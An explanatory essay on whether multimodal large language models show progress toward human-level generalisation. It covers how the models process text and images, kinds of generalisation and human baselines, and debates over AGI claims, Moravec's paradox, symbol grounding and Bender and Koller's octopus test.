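# Whether multimodal large language models show real progress toward human-level generalisation

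## What the models are and what "human-level generalisation" means

A multimodal large language model is a neural network that takes in text together with images, sound or video, and usually answers in text. Nearly all such models are generative pre-trained transformers (GPTs), which developers first train on a very large body of data to predict the next piece of a sequence, and then train further to be useful. OpenAI introduced the first GPT, which handled only text, in 2018. Its successors now match or beat people on many tests of knowledge and reasoning, but researchers disagree about whether this shows progress toward human-level generalisation. A model with that ability would do about as well as people do on tasks and in conditions that differ from those in training. Researchers disagree partly about the evidence, but much of the disagreement arises because "human level" and "generalisation"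 each have more than one meaning, and a test result can support a claim under one meaning and be irrelevant under another.

### Predicting the next token

A GPT works on tokens, which for text are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Gemma 4, a family of models that anyone can download, has a vocabulary of 262,000 entries, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers called the transformer, in which a mechanism called attention lets each position use information from the positions before it. The network then gives every entry in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. In training, the penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.7 if that probability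 was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the network's weights, which are the strengths of its connections, to reduce the loss, and repeats this over an enormous number of tokens.

This objective directly rewards accurate prediction, not factual knowledge or reasoning. But a network that has learned some chemistry will predict the next word of a chemistry textbook better than one that has learned only the grammar, so training for prediction also indirectly encourages the network to learn chemistry. Researchers disagree about how far this effect extends.

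According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than a hundred independent experts, this first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then includes supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on selected examples for a particular use, and reinforcement learning, in which they reward some outputs and penalise others. The rewards depend on human judgements or, in mathematics and programming, on whether the answer is correct. Developers also train "reasoning systems" to write out intermediate steps before answering. The report finds that earlier gains came mostly from larger models and more data, but that during 2025 gains came increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. This matters for generalisation because automatic checks exist mainly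 for tasks with a definite right answer, and most tests of AI consist of such tasks too. Training and testing have therefore grown more alike, even where no test question has leaked into the training data.

### How a picture becomes tokens

*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives figures for how Gemma 3, the predecessor of Gemma 4, processes an image. The software cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives a grid of 64 by 64, or 4,096 patches. The vision encoder, a separate network with about 417 million weights, turns the patches into vectors. A pooling step then averages neighbouring vectors to produce a grid of 16 by 16, or 256 vectors. Finally, a linear layer converts each vector to the length that the language model uses for words, and the 256 vectors go into the prompt alongside the words of the question. The language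 model processes them like extra tokens of context, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains of a similar system, so the transformer itself needs no change.

Each of those 256 tokens stands for a square of 56 by 56 pixels. The averaging is not the same as blurring the photograph, because the encoder has already mixed information between patches. But the number of tokens is the same whether the image shows a blank wall or a page of small print. Gemma 4 is more flexible, allowing up to 1,120 tokens per image. Its 12-billion-parameter version (parameters are the weights) has no encoder. A single matrix multiplication converts raw patches of 48 by 48 pixels into vectors, and the software adds each patch's coordinates. An encoder seems to be useful but not necessary, since this version still scored 88.4 on InfographicVQA, a set of questions about infographics, against 92.0 for the much larger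 31-billion-parameter version, which has an encoder.

Sound and video enter the models in similar ways. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 cuts audio into 40-millisecond chunks, each a list of 640 numbers. Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, takes video frames in groups of four and averages them over time before they reach the language model (Kimi Team, *Kimi K2.5*, 2026). *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the inputs and outputs of 43 recent models. Its table has columns for text, images, audio and video, but none for touch, force or limb position.

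These models also learn differently from images than from text. *More Than Seeing* (2026) describes the common form of training, in which image vectors and words sit in one sequence but the loss counts only the words. The model never has to predict what a picture will look like, so a detail in an image changes the weights only if it helps to predict nearby text. This does not hold for models that produce pictures or video, such as the one in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026), which takes in text, images, audio and video and produces video with sound. But 16 of the 43 models in the table by An and colleagues produce only text.

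### Adding sight to a finished model, or training on it from the start

The simplest recipe joins two models that have already been trained. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) connected an existing image encoder to an existing chatbot model with one trainable matrix W, which multiplies the encoder's output Z to produce the image tokens H. They first trained W alone on 595,000 pairs of images and captions, then trained W and the language model together on 158,000 examples of questions and answers about images. A text-only version of GPT-4 had written those examples from captions and lists of object coordinates, so the resulting model, LLaVA, learned a good part of what it says about pictures from a model that was not given the images.

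Developers still build many multimodal models by adding vision to a language model trained on text alone. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) reports that a ready-made vision encoder did worse in such models than one trained from scratch, mostly on charts, on reading text in images and on questions that depend on visual detail. The paper hypothesises that the ready-made encoder misses fine detail and that a language model that already relies on text has to reshape the encoder's output.

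The alternative is to mix the media from the start of training. Researchers call such models "native", though they use the word loosely. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) uses it for models with no pre-trained parts. Kimi Team apply it to K2.5, which they built on a language model already trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models and found no inherent advantage in giving images their own encoder when the whole model is trained from scratch.

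Two studies of when to introduce images during training appear to conflict. Kimi Team held the total amounts of text and image data fixed and introduced the images at the start, halfway through, or after 80% of training. Starting early gave scores of 43.8 on visual reasoning and 45.5 on knowledge from text, compared with 39.0 and 43.1 for starting late. Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, instead found a trade-off, with early mixing protecting text ability and late mixing favouring vision. However, they measured vision by prediction loss on captions, and a lower loss did not bring better scores on vision benchmarks. The advantage of late mixing also shrank as models grew to 3.5 billion parameters, the largest size they tested.

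One of their fitted numbers bears on whether learning in one medium carries over to another. For predicting captions, a token of plain text was worth about 0.013 of a caption token, so it took about 77 text tokens to match one. For documents that mix text with images, a text token was worth slightly more than a token of the mixed data. Captions are short and oddly phrased, so the gap may come as much from their style as from the presence of pictures. Kimi Team report transfer in the other direction. After reinforcement learning on visual tasks, K2.5 rose from 84.7 to 86.4 on MMLU-Pro, a text-only test of knowledge. This is a before-and-after comparison, so more training of some other kind might have helped as well.

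### Three kinds of generalisation

A robot that has learned to fold towels from several hundred demonstrations in one laundry room could generalise in three ways. If it can fold a towel it has never handled, a little larger and of another colour, it has generalised to a new item of a familiar type. If it can fold towels in a stranger's bathroom, where the light is dim, the only surface is a narrow shelf, and the cues and movements it learned no longer quite fit, it has generalised to changed conditions. If it can learn to pack a suitcase with clothes, it has generalised to a new kind of task. Knowing how to fold helps, but packing also requires decisions that towels did not, such as what goes at the bottom and what to leave behind when the lid will not close.

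Doing well at one of these is weak evidence of doing well at the next, and this also applies outside robotics. An unseen exam question in organic chemistry is a new item of a familiar type, and most benchmarks consist of such items. The same question in a language that is rare online is a changed condition, and the *International AI Safety Report* notes that performance tends to drop in such languages. A game whose rules nobody has explained is, for most models, a new kind of task. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, remark that writers often use "human-level intelligence" loosely for any system with general ability. Their own account emphasises new tasks, describing a general system as one that applies limited and uncertain knowledge to problems in entirely different contexts without additional training.

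Whether a task is new depends on the learner's history. Packing a suitcase is hardly new to a robot that has packed boxes for a year. Outsiders can seldom tell whether a task is new to a model trained on a large part of the internet, because developers disclose little about the training data. Sometimes the data includes the test questions themselves, which researchers call contamination. People also bring past experience to a test, so it is far from obvious how to compare them fairly with models. The amount of help the learner gets matters too. "Zero-shot" success means success without any training or examples for the particular task. A person who needed one demonstration and a machine that needed ten thousand may get the same score, even though only the person has generalised far.

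### Human level: which humans, and how measured

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on those tasks. The choice of group can determine whether a model counts as "human level". A six-year-old can roughly fold a towel in an unfamiliar bathroom but would fail any law exam, and an ordinary adult can pack a suitcase but would fail graduate chemistry. A machine could outscore chemists and still fold towels worse than the child, which would make it "human level" by one comparison and not by the other.

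Expert baselines also vary. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design research experiments, has one of the more demanding ones. It recruited 24 people with directly relevant research experience and paid them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two people attempted each task, and the baseline is the best human attempt, so a model could beat the typical expert in that group and still fall short of the baseline.

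The set-up changes the score even when the same people take the test. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took 960 questions about images from ten benchmarks and reduced each to a choice between two answers, so guessing would score 50%. It varied how long people saw the image and whether they knew the question beforehand.

| Image on screen | Question first appears | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
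| 80 milliseconds | after the image | 66.9% |
| 80 milliseconds | before the image | 68.7% |
| as long as the viewer likes | after the image | 75.8% |
| as long as the viewer likes | before the image | 81.0% |

Of the 20 models that Kang and colleagues tested, 13 beat the people in the top row and 6 beat those in the bottom row. Many of the 20 are old or small, so these counts don't show how the best systems of late 2026 compare with people, but they do show that the result for seven models depends on which human score is used. People can also do better than 81%. On V*, a benchmark of small details in large images, the published human score is about 99%, while participants in this study reached at most 61%, probably because they could not zoom in.

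Readers usually lack the information to make such allowances. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 reports introducing image-question benchmarks and found that 52 gave no human baseline and only one stated a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, calls for reports to state the number of participants, the time they had, and any important difference between the human and machine tests.

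A definition of human-level generalisation must also specify whether average or worst performance counts. The *International AI Safety Report* describes current abilities as "jagged", with excellent results on hard benchmarks but failures at some basic tasks. An average score hides this unevenness. A per-step score also hides how often whole tasks fail. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a twenty-step task without error only about 36% of the time, if its errors are independent and it cannot correct them. Average performance may be the right measure for a chatbot, but worst-case performance matters more for a machine working unsupervised in a kitchen. People's abilities are also uneven, so a standard that penalises a model for its weakest subject should likewise penalise a chemist for not knowing contract law.

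Researchers have reached three broad conclusions about these models. Some hold that the breadth of the models' abilities already amounts to general intelligence near the human level. Others hold that fluency with symbols does not include the harder part, which is perceiving and acting in the physical world. Mumuni and Mumuni lean this way when they list embodiment (having a body that senses and acts) among the missing foundations. Still others hold that even a high test score measures only skill at the tested tasks and does not show how well the system would handle anything else.

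## The view that the models are close to human-level generality

In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft released *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper on OpenAI's model GPT-4. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) credits the paper with explicitly claiming that large language models have a form of general intelligence. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine whose abilities are about as broad as a person's, though writers disagree about how strong those abilities must be. According to AIwire's *Has GPT-4 Ignited the Fuse of Artificial General Intelligence?* (2023), the researchers had six months' access to a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet tuned for public release. They reported that it could solve new and difficult tasks in mathematics, coding, vision, medicine, law and psychology without special prompting.

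Their method was closer to an interview than to a benchmark. In Microsoft's *AI Frontiers*, Bubeck recalls worrying that any impressive answer might already be on the internet, in which case the model was only matching patterns. Bubeck therefore looked for a request that nobody was likely to have made before, and asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a programming language for making diagrams. Bubeck calls this the "awestruck moment". The team also asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, and GPT-4 gave a plausible plan, according to Axios' *Where AI evolves from here* (2023). Unusual requests make copying less likely, but a few striking successes don't show how often a model fails. Outside experts could not check the claims because the public version of GPT-4 differed from the one in the paper, according to a New York Times report reprinted by the Deccan Herald.

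Later that year, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford went further in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, arguing that the models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI and that later generations would see them as its first true examples. They compared the models to ENIAC, the slow and unreliable 1945 machine that people now recognise as the first general-purpose electronic computer. They held that the models were general in five respects: the topics they cover, the tasks they perform, the media they handle, the languages they use, and their ability to follow new instructions. The last is the most relevant to generalisation, because the model has to work from a description of the task instead of from training on it. For example, a user can invent a category, such as "equiantonyms" (pairs of words with opposite meanings and the same number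 of letters), and ask for examples without giving any.

They limited the claim to information tasks that people can do, that can be posed and answered in natural language, and that have a measurable result, which excludes physical tasks such as folding a towel. Agüera y Arcas still held the view in September 2026, telling Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that generality and level of ability are separate dimensions. On this account, the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman only at a narrow task. Language makes all the other tasks possible, on the same account, because predicting text well requires knowledge of the world. Musser points out that this isn't true of people, who can lose their language to brain damage and still play chess or do mathematics.

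By then technology executives were making the claim too. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither specified a definition or a test. Four academics at the University of California San Diego make the case with stated premises.

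### The argument of Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a Comment in the journal *Nature*, answer yes. The four work across philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science. Erika Johnson, who wrote the university's own account of the article, reports that they look for breadth, meaning abilities in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within each. They don't propose a single decisive test. Instead they describe three tiers of increasingly demanding evidence:

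- **Turing-test tier:** basic literacy and adequate conversation. The name comes from Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to ask whether a machine could pass as human in a written conversation.
- **Expert tier:** gold medals at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several domains, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman tier:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

Chen and colleagues hold that the best models already meet the first two tiers, and that almost no human meets the last. For the Turing test, they could cite a March 2025 result in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans. Judges who find a machine more human than people are probably responding to its manner, which is a poor guide to what it can do. The argument depends mostly on the expert tier.

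The argument that connects this evidence to the conclusion is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best account for what we observe. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Individual humans have general intelligence, although none of them is free of error or masters every field.
2. We attribute it to other people without looking inside their heads, because it best explains how they talk, behave and solve problems.
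3. We should judge machines by the same standard, unless they lack something that intelligence requires. A body, independent goals and a human way of learning are not requirements.
4. Current models show broad and deep abilities, and the evidence for this is stronger than what we usually ask of a person.
5. Current models therefore have general intelligence.

The argument is strong against some common objections. One is that models state falsehoods with confidence, but people have false memories and cognitive biases and are still considered generally intelligent. Another is that no model is good at everything, which is also true of people. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to find a relevant difference between people and models, or argue that the models' abilities are less broad or deep than they look.

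### Whether the definition begs the question

The philosopher Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, objects to the definition on which Chen and colleagues base their argument. They use a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Feser argues that this is circular, because "cognitive" tasks are usually just those that require intelligence. Feser also considers it too broad, because a good imitation of intelligence would satisfy it, just as pyrite would satisfy a definition of gold as a yellow metal. Feser would define intelligence by what lies behind the abilities, namely forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning logically from one proposition to another.

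The charge of circularity is easy to answer, because Chen and colleagues could replace "cognitive tasks" with a list of tasks and lose very little. They also rely less on a strict definition than on clear cases, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which do not. The gold example is harder for them to answer, but it supports their view as well as Feser's. Long before anyone knew about atomic structure, people could tell gold from pyrite by weighing it, scratching it and putting it in acid. They needed harder tests, and the tiers are meant to supply harder tests for general intelligence.

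Feser argues that no test of behaviour, however hard, could show that a machine is intelligent. He says computers respond to the physical form of symbols and not to their meaning, so they can only simulate intelligence, much as a stage magician can only simulate magic. But this assumes that such a process can't amount to understanding, which is the point in dispute. A commenter under Feser's essay asks how people learn what words mean, given that they too have only physical signals to learn from. The comparison with magic also fails for many intellectual tasks, because a magician only appears to cut an assistant in two, while a machine can produce a proof that is actually correct.

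Feser's objection therefore bears more on whether to call the models intelligent than on whether they generalise. A model that did as well as people on unfamiliar tasks would have human-level generalisation whether or not it understood anything.

*Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that many people use interchangeably with superintelligence and that brings to mind science-fiction robots. But Chen and colleagues say explicitly that they don't mean superintelligence, and they could drop the term without changing any premise. The more damaging objection in *Turing cycles* is that human-level intelligence is a "complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer to the title question is yes in one sense and no in another. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, similarly reject a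 single scale, and expect AI to combine superhuman abilities in some domains with subhuman ones in others. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had accepted something close to this in 2023, when they called for a scorecard with many dimensions instead of a yes or no. But a scorecard doesn't determine which low scores a system can have and still count as near the human level.

### Whether behaviour is enough evidence

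In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin offers an old counterexample. A machine that looked up its replies in a table of every possible typed conversation, each listed with a sensible next reply, would converse perfectly without being intelligent. Maudlin grants that the table would be larger than the visible universe but considers this irrelevant. He is right if the claim is that intelligence simply *is* a kind of behaviour. But an inference to the best explanation only has to be better than explanations that might actually be true, and no such table exists.

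Maudlin also argues that the inference must take account of everything we know, including where the behaviour came from. A quick look is enough to identify fruit in a grocery shop, but not if many people have been trying to make convincing fakes. This seems right, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig concede a version of it. When a person passes a law exam, we assume that they can handle related questions and tasks. Developers often tune a model narrowly to the kind of question in the exam, so the same score is weaker evidence about the model. Asking for more evidence from a machine than from a person therefore need not be bias, and Chen and colleagues are too quick to treat it as such. But needing more evidence does not amount to Maudlin's further claim that output alone could never be enough.

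Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, argues that we can't infer intelligence from models' behaviour because we already have another explanation for it. We don't fully know how human minds produce behaviour, so we explain it by intelligence. But we know that language models work by statistical optimisation of token prediction, and Vannacci holds that this is enough to explain what they do. Establishing that they have general intelligence would require showing behaviour that this mechanism could not fully explain.

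This sets a test that humans might fail as well. If neuroscientists one day explained all human behaviour in terms of cells and signals, people would still be intelligent. We can also know what a network was trained to do without knowing what it learned in order to do it. Leon Bergen, one of the four academics, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building these systems. Token prediction is also only the first stage of training. Vannacci's letter shows that general intelligence is not the only candidate explanation, but it does not show that the two explanations conflict.

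*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, describes a study in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. Their final ratings often agreed, but they used different criteria. When the evidence was mixed or incomplete, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently, even when told that the evidence was uncertain. This is a good reason not to rely on matching final answers. But the researchers found the difference by observing behaviour more closely, so the study supports improving behavioural tests rather than abandoning them.

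### Which premise the later evidence bears on

Much of the dispute in early 2026 concerned the premise about breadth and depth. Critics said that models recombine patterns from their training data and so must fail on truly new problems. Some said that models can interpolate between known examples but not extrapolate beyond them. In the comments on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, one reader wrote that there was no reason to expect original proofs from language models. Another replied that the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation is hard to apply, because almost anything new counts as extrapolation when the inputs are this complex.

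Quattrociocchi and colleagues discounted models' earlier proofs for problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, arguing that the models had mostly searched and recombined existing techniques and that some of the problems were merely obscure. The objection about obscurity doesn't apply to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed an AI-generated proof that addresses this problem, and used GPT-6 Astra to formalise and verify the argument. This counts heavily against the prediction about original proofs, and a result of this kind belongs in the tier that Chen and colleagues had left open. It is strong evidence for depth but weaker evidence for breadth, because mathematics is unusually easy to check and to practise. AGI Society adds that the proof came from an internal model more capable than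 GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't directly support the claims that Brockman and Huang made about Astra. A fair comparison with a person should assess one system, not combine the best results of several.

The later evidence gives much less support to the premise that learning as humans do is inessential. Critics say that children learn a concept from a few examples while models need vast amounts of data. Chen and colleagues answer that a chess master who needed ten years to reach mastery is as good as one who needed one year. The two are equally good at chess, but if both had to take up an unfamiliar game tomorrow, most people would bet on the faster learner. Generalisation to a new kind of task depends on this ability to learn quickly. Models can pick up a task from a prompt, but *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), which credits them with real understanding in bounded domains,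 notes that they do not learn persistently from experience.

One defence of the view lowers the standard for general intelligence. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell reserve the word "intelligence" for doing more with less, through compression and analogy. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) objects that this would rule out almost all intelligent human action, since human expertise is itself brittle and specific to a domain. By that reasoning, a system made of millions of specialised modules should also count as generally intelligent. Perhaps it should, but such a system could cover an enormous range of tasks and still be unable to handle anything outside it. The lower standard therefore leaves out much of what makes generality useful, such as being able to go from folding towels to packing a suitcase.

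### Goals and bodies

Chen and colleagues accept that current models do not form independent goals, and compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which gave accurate answers only when asked. Will Conner, another commenter at Daily Nous, objects that a generally intelligent system plausibly has to form new goals when it meets a new situation. There is now some evidence that models can do part of this, since GPT-6 Astra did well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive tasks in which the system must work out the goal for itself. But working out a goal set by a designer is easier than deciding what is worth doing. A reader at Leiter Reports suggests that companies deliberately prevent models from deciding what is worth doing, because a product with unpredictable goals would be dangerous.

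Chen and colleagues argue that general intelligence does not depend on motor ability, and that critics who demand a body are biased towards the human case. Their examples are an alien that communicates only by radio, which they say people would still call intelligent, and the physicist Stephen Hawking, whose intelligence was not diminished by having to interact with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

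Daniel Story, also commenting at Daily Nous, points out that the authors defined general intelligence by the tasks that humans can do. Some of those tasks involve movement, so it is strange to call the demand for movement a bias. Conner adds that people who think a body matters are often concerned with feedback, meaning the ability to act, sense the result and adjust. Hawking grew up with a working body and lost the use of it as an adult, so his life shows that intelligence can survive without much movement, but not whether it can develop without any. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, object to comparing AI with individuals at all, because they see human intelligence as social and collective as well as embodied.

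Chen and colleagues can avoid Story's objection by leaving motor tasks out of the definition. Their conclusion would then cover roughly what Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claimed in 2023, which was competence at tasks that can be posed and answered in language.

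## The view that language is easier than perceiving and acting

Many roboticists and cognitive scientists think that perceiving and acting make up the larger and harder part of intelligence, and that machines became fluent with words first because words are easier. If they are right, the definition omits much of intelligence by leaving out movement, and a model could pass a law exam and still lack most of what a person uses to fold a towel in an unfamiliar bathroom. Supporters give several independent arguments for this view, and some have held up much better than others.

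### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. This observation is known as Moravec's paradox. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) illustrates it with two tasks. People find it hard to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads but easy to draw a box around each cat in a photograph. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s, but software didn't match people at drawing the boxes until the 2010s.

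Moravec gave an evolutionary explanation. Animals have been sensing and moving for so long that natural selection has greatly refined these skills, and they work so well that we don't notice how much they involve. Moravec estimated that abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. It feels difficult because we are still bad at it, not because it is difficult in itself. If this is right, skills that evolved earlier should generally be harder to engineer.

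In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disputes both the paradox and the explanation for it. He argues that a proper test would take a fair sample of tasks and rate how hard each is for people and for machines, and that nobody has done this. Researchers instead consider the tasks that interest them. They ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, and seldom discuss tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts. The remaining tasks are easy for one and hard for the other, so they will show the paradox whatever the full set looks like. This is a good objection to the paradox as a general law. It does not affect the narrower claim that perception and movement are harder to automate than they look, and most people who cite Moravec need only that claim.

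The evolutionary explanation is weaker. Computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until around 2012, when deep learning on graphics chips suddenly improved object recognition. Arvind Narayanan points out that most of the scientific ideas behind deep learning existed before Moravec published the book. The explanation also implies that vision should be harder for machines than language, because it is far older, yet machines could recognise objects in photographs years before they could hold a conversation.

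Arvind Narayanan suggests that reasoning is hard for machines wherever they can't get quick and accurate feedback on their attempts. Such feedback is available in chess but not in law. Recent progress in mathematics fits this, because a computer can check a proof. A similar explanation may hold for robots, since practice in the physical world is slow and recorded practice is scarce. It matters whether this explanation or the evolutionary one is right, because a shortage of data can end fairly suddenly, whereas a difficulty that took evolution hundreds of millions of years to solve seems likely to last longer.

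### How words get their meaning

A second argument, about meaning, comes from Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). Harnad considered programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules that depend only on the symbols' shapes. People can interpret the symbols, but the meaning is then in people's heads, as it is with the words in a book. Harnad compared such a program to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. A code-breaker might manage it by drawing on a first language and some knowledge of the world, but someone with no first language would keep looking up one meaningless string after another. The symbol grounding problem is how a symbol can have a meaning that depends neither on an outside interpreter nor only on other symbols.

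Harnad aimed this at symbolic AI, whereas the philosopher John Searle had aimed a related argument, the Chinese Room, at neural networks as well. Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, stress this difference, and add that Harnad thought the problem could be solved. The proposed solution has three layers:

- **Iconic representations** are internal copies of what reaches the senses, such as the shapes that a horse casts on the retina. They allow a system to tell two horses apart.
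- **Categorical representations** keep only the features that reliably separate horses from everything else, which allows the system to name a horse. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn them from examples paired with names.
- **Symbolic representations** combine the names. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and then identify the first zebra they meet.

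Most words can get their meaning from other words, provided that enough basic ones are connected directly to the senses. The symbol grounding problem is less damaging to multimodal models than one might expect, because training a network on images paired with words is close to what Harnad proposed. His behavioural test requires a system to discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to, but not to pick them up.

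*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) reports that Harnad argued in 2024 that adding images merely replaces the Chinese–Chinese dictionary with a Chinese–image dictionary, because a model encodes images statistically and does not perceive them. But a retina also encodes light, so Harnad needs to explain what perceiving adds to encoding. The obvious candidate is action, since an animal can move its head and find out whether the view changes as expected. If action is what the models lack, however, his objection is about interaction and no longer shows that words lack meaning for a system that has seen what they refer to.

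### The octopus test

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) apply the grounding problem to language models. They define meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is something a speaker might intend to communicate with it. Understanding an expression means recovering *i* from *e*. Speakers' intentions concern things outside language, so a learner given only text receives *e* without *i*.

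In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands chat by telegraph through an underwater cable, which a very intelligent octopus taps. The octopus knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how the second speaker will reply. Then it cuts the cable and takes that speaker's place. It manages small talk, but when the first speaker describes a newly invented coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it can only say something like "Cool idea, great job!", because it doesn't know what *coconut* and *rope* refer to. Later, a bear attacks the first speaker, who has some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them, and the octopus can't help. Bender and Koller tried a version of the bear request on GPT-2, which generated "You're not going to get away with this!"

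As a prediction about behaviour, this now looks wrong, because current models give sensible advice about bears, sticks and catapults. One reason is that a model has read text by millions of people, many of whom have written about bears, whereas the octopus overheard only two people. Bender and Koller argued that the amount of text is irrelevant, because people keep having new things to say and the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many replies. But a network can also learn general relationships, such as that between the length of a stick and how far away it keeps an animal, and apply them to cases that nobody has described.

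Bender and Koller could answer that sensible advice doesn't require understanding. They argued similarly about systems that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, with no example translations. If these became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, Bender and Koller wrote, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. However, any success could be explained like this. No result could then count against their thesis, but it would no longer predict which tasks a text-only system can't do, and those predictions are what matter for generalisation.

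The argument also applies to fewer systems than it did in 2020. Bender and Koller allowed that a learner could acquire some meaning from data that connects words with something else. In one of their examples, a model trained only on the text of computer programs could not learn what happens when they run, but tests that state the correct output for a given input would provide partial grounding. In another, a model trained on English text and separate, unlabelled photographs could not count the jumping dogs in a picture, but captions would link the words to the images. Developers now train models on captioned images and reward them for code that works, so these models, unlike the octopus, learn from data that connects words with something else.

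### What text leaves out

Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020), in *Experience Grounds Language*, replaced the yes-or-no question with five "World Scopes": a curated collection of text, the internet, perception, embodiment, and social interaction. Each scope gives a learner access to more of what language is about than the one before. They thought text was insufficient mainly because of reporting bias. People don't bother to write down what everyone can see, so the most common facts about the world may be rare in text. They offered questions that a learner limited to a lower scope should struggle to answer.

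| Question | What they expected a learner to need |
|---|---|
| Did I park in the compact space because it looked *big* enough or *small* enough? | more than text |
| Will this car fit through that tunnel? | perception |
| Would a ceramic or a paper plate make a better frisbee? | embodiment |
| Is an orange more like a baseball or more like a banana? | embodiment, for a full answer |

For the last question, they expected a model trained on the internet to have learned that oranges and baseballs both roll. A model with vision might detect that an orange deforms more easily. Only an agent that had handled an orange, a baseball and a banana would learn that the orange and the baseball are similar in weight and texture, while the orange and the banana both have a peel and can be eaten.

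Chatbots now answer questions like these easily, and the explanation of the orange shows why, since it describes in words what the learner was supposed to need hands to discover. People write down much, but not all, of what they learn by handling things, and Bisk and colleagues seem to have underestimated how much a model could piece together from this writing. They also saw signs that training on text was yielding smaller gains. On LAMBADA, a test in which a model predicts a missing word, models with 1.5, 8.3 and 17 billion parameters all scored below 68%, and a model with 175 billion gained only about 8 points more. But they were extrapolating from a few models trained in much the same way, and developers later found other sources of improvement, including post-training.

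Both papers also argue from how children learn language. Bisk and colleagues repeat the saying that you can't learn language from the radio. Bender and Koller cite an experiment in which infants learning English picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from a person but not from television. This is good evidence about children, but language models learned fluent language from text alone, so what children need is a poor guide to what machines need.

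A model that correctly explains how to throw a plate may still be unable to throw one. Some knowledge of texture, weight and effort may also never be captured in words or pictures, a possibility that experiments on particular concepts could test.

### Why joining media together might not help

A developer could try to reach human-level generality by adding one medium at a time, first images, then sound, then actions. Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, argues in The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (2025) that this will not work in the near term. He starts from the premise that a general intelligence must be able to solve physical problems such as repairing a car, untying a knot or preparing food. Chen, Belkin and colleagues would reject that premise, so his argument gives them no reason to accept his conclusion. For anyone who accepts the premise, the question is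 whether models learn enough about the physical world from symbols.

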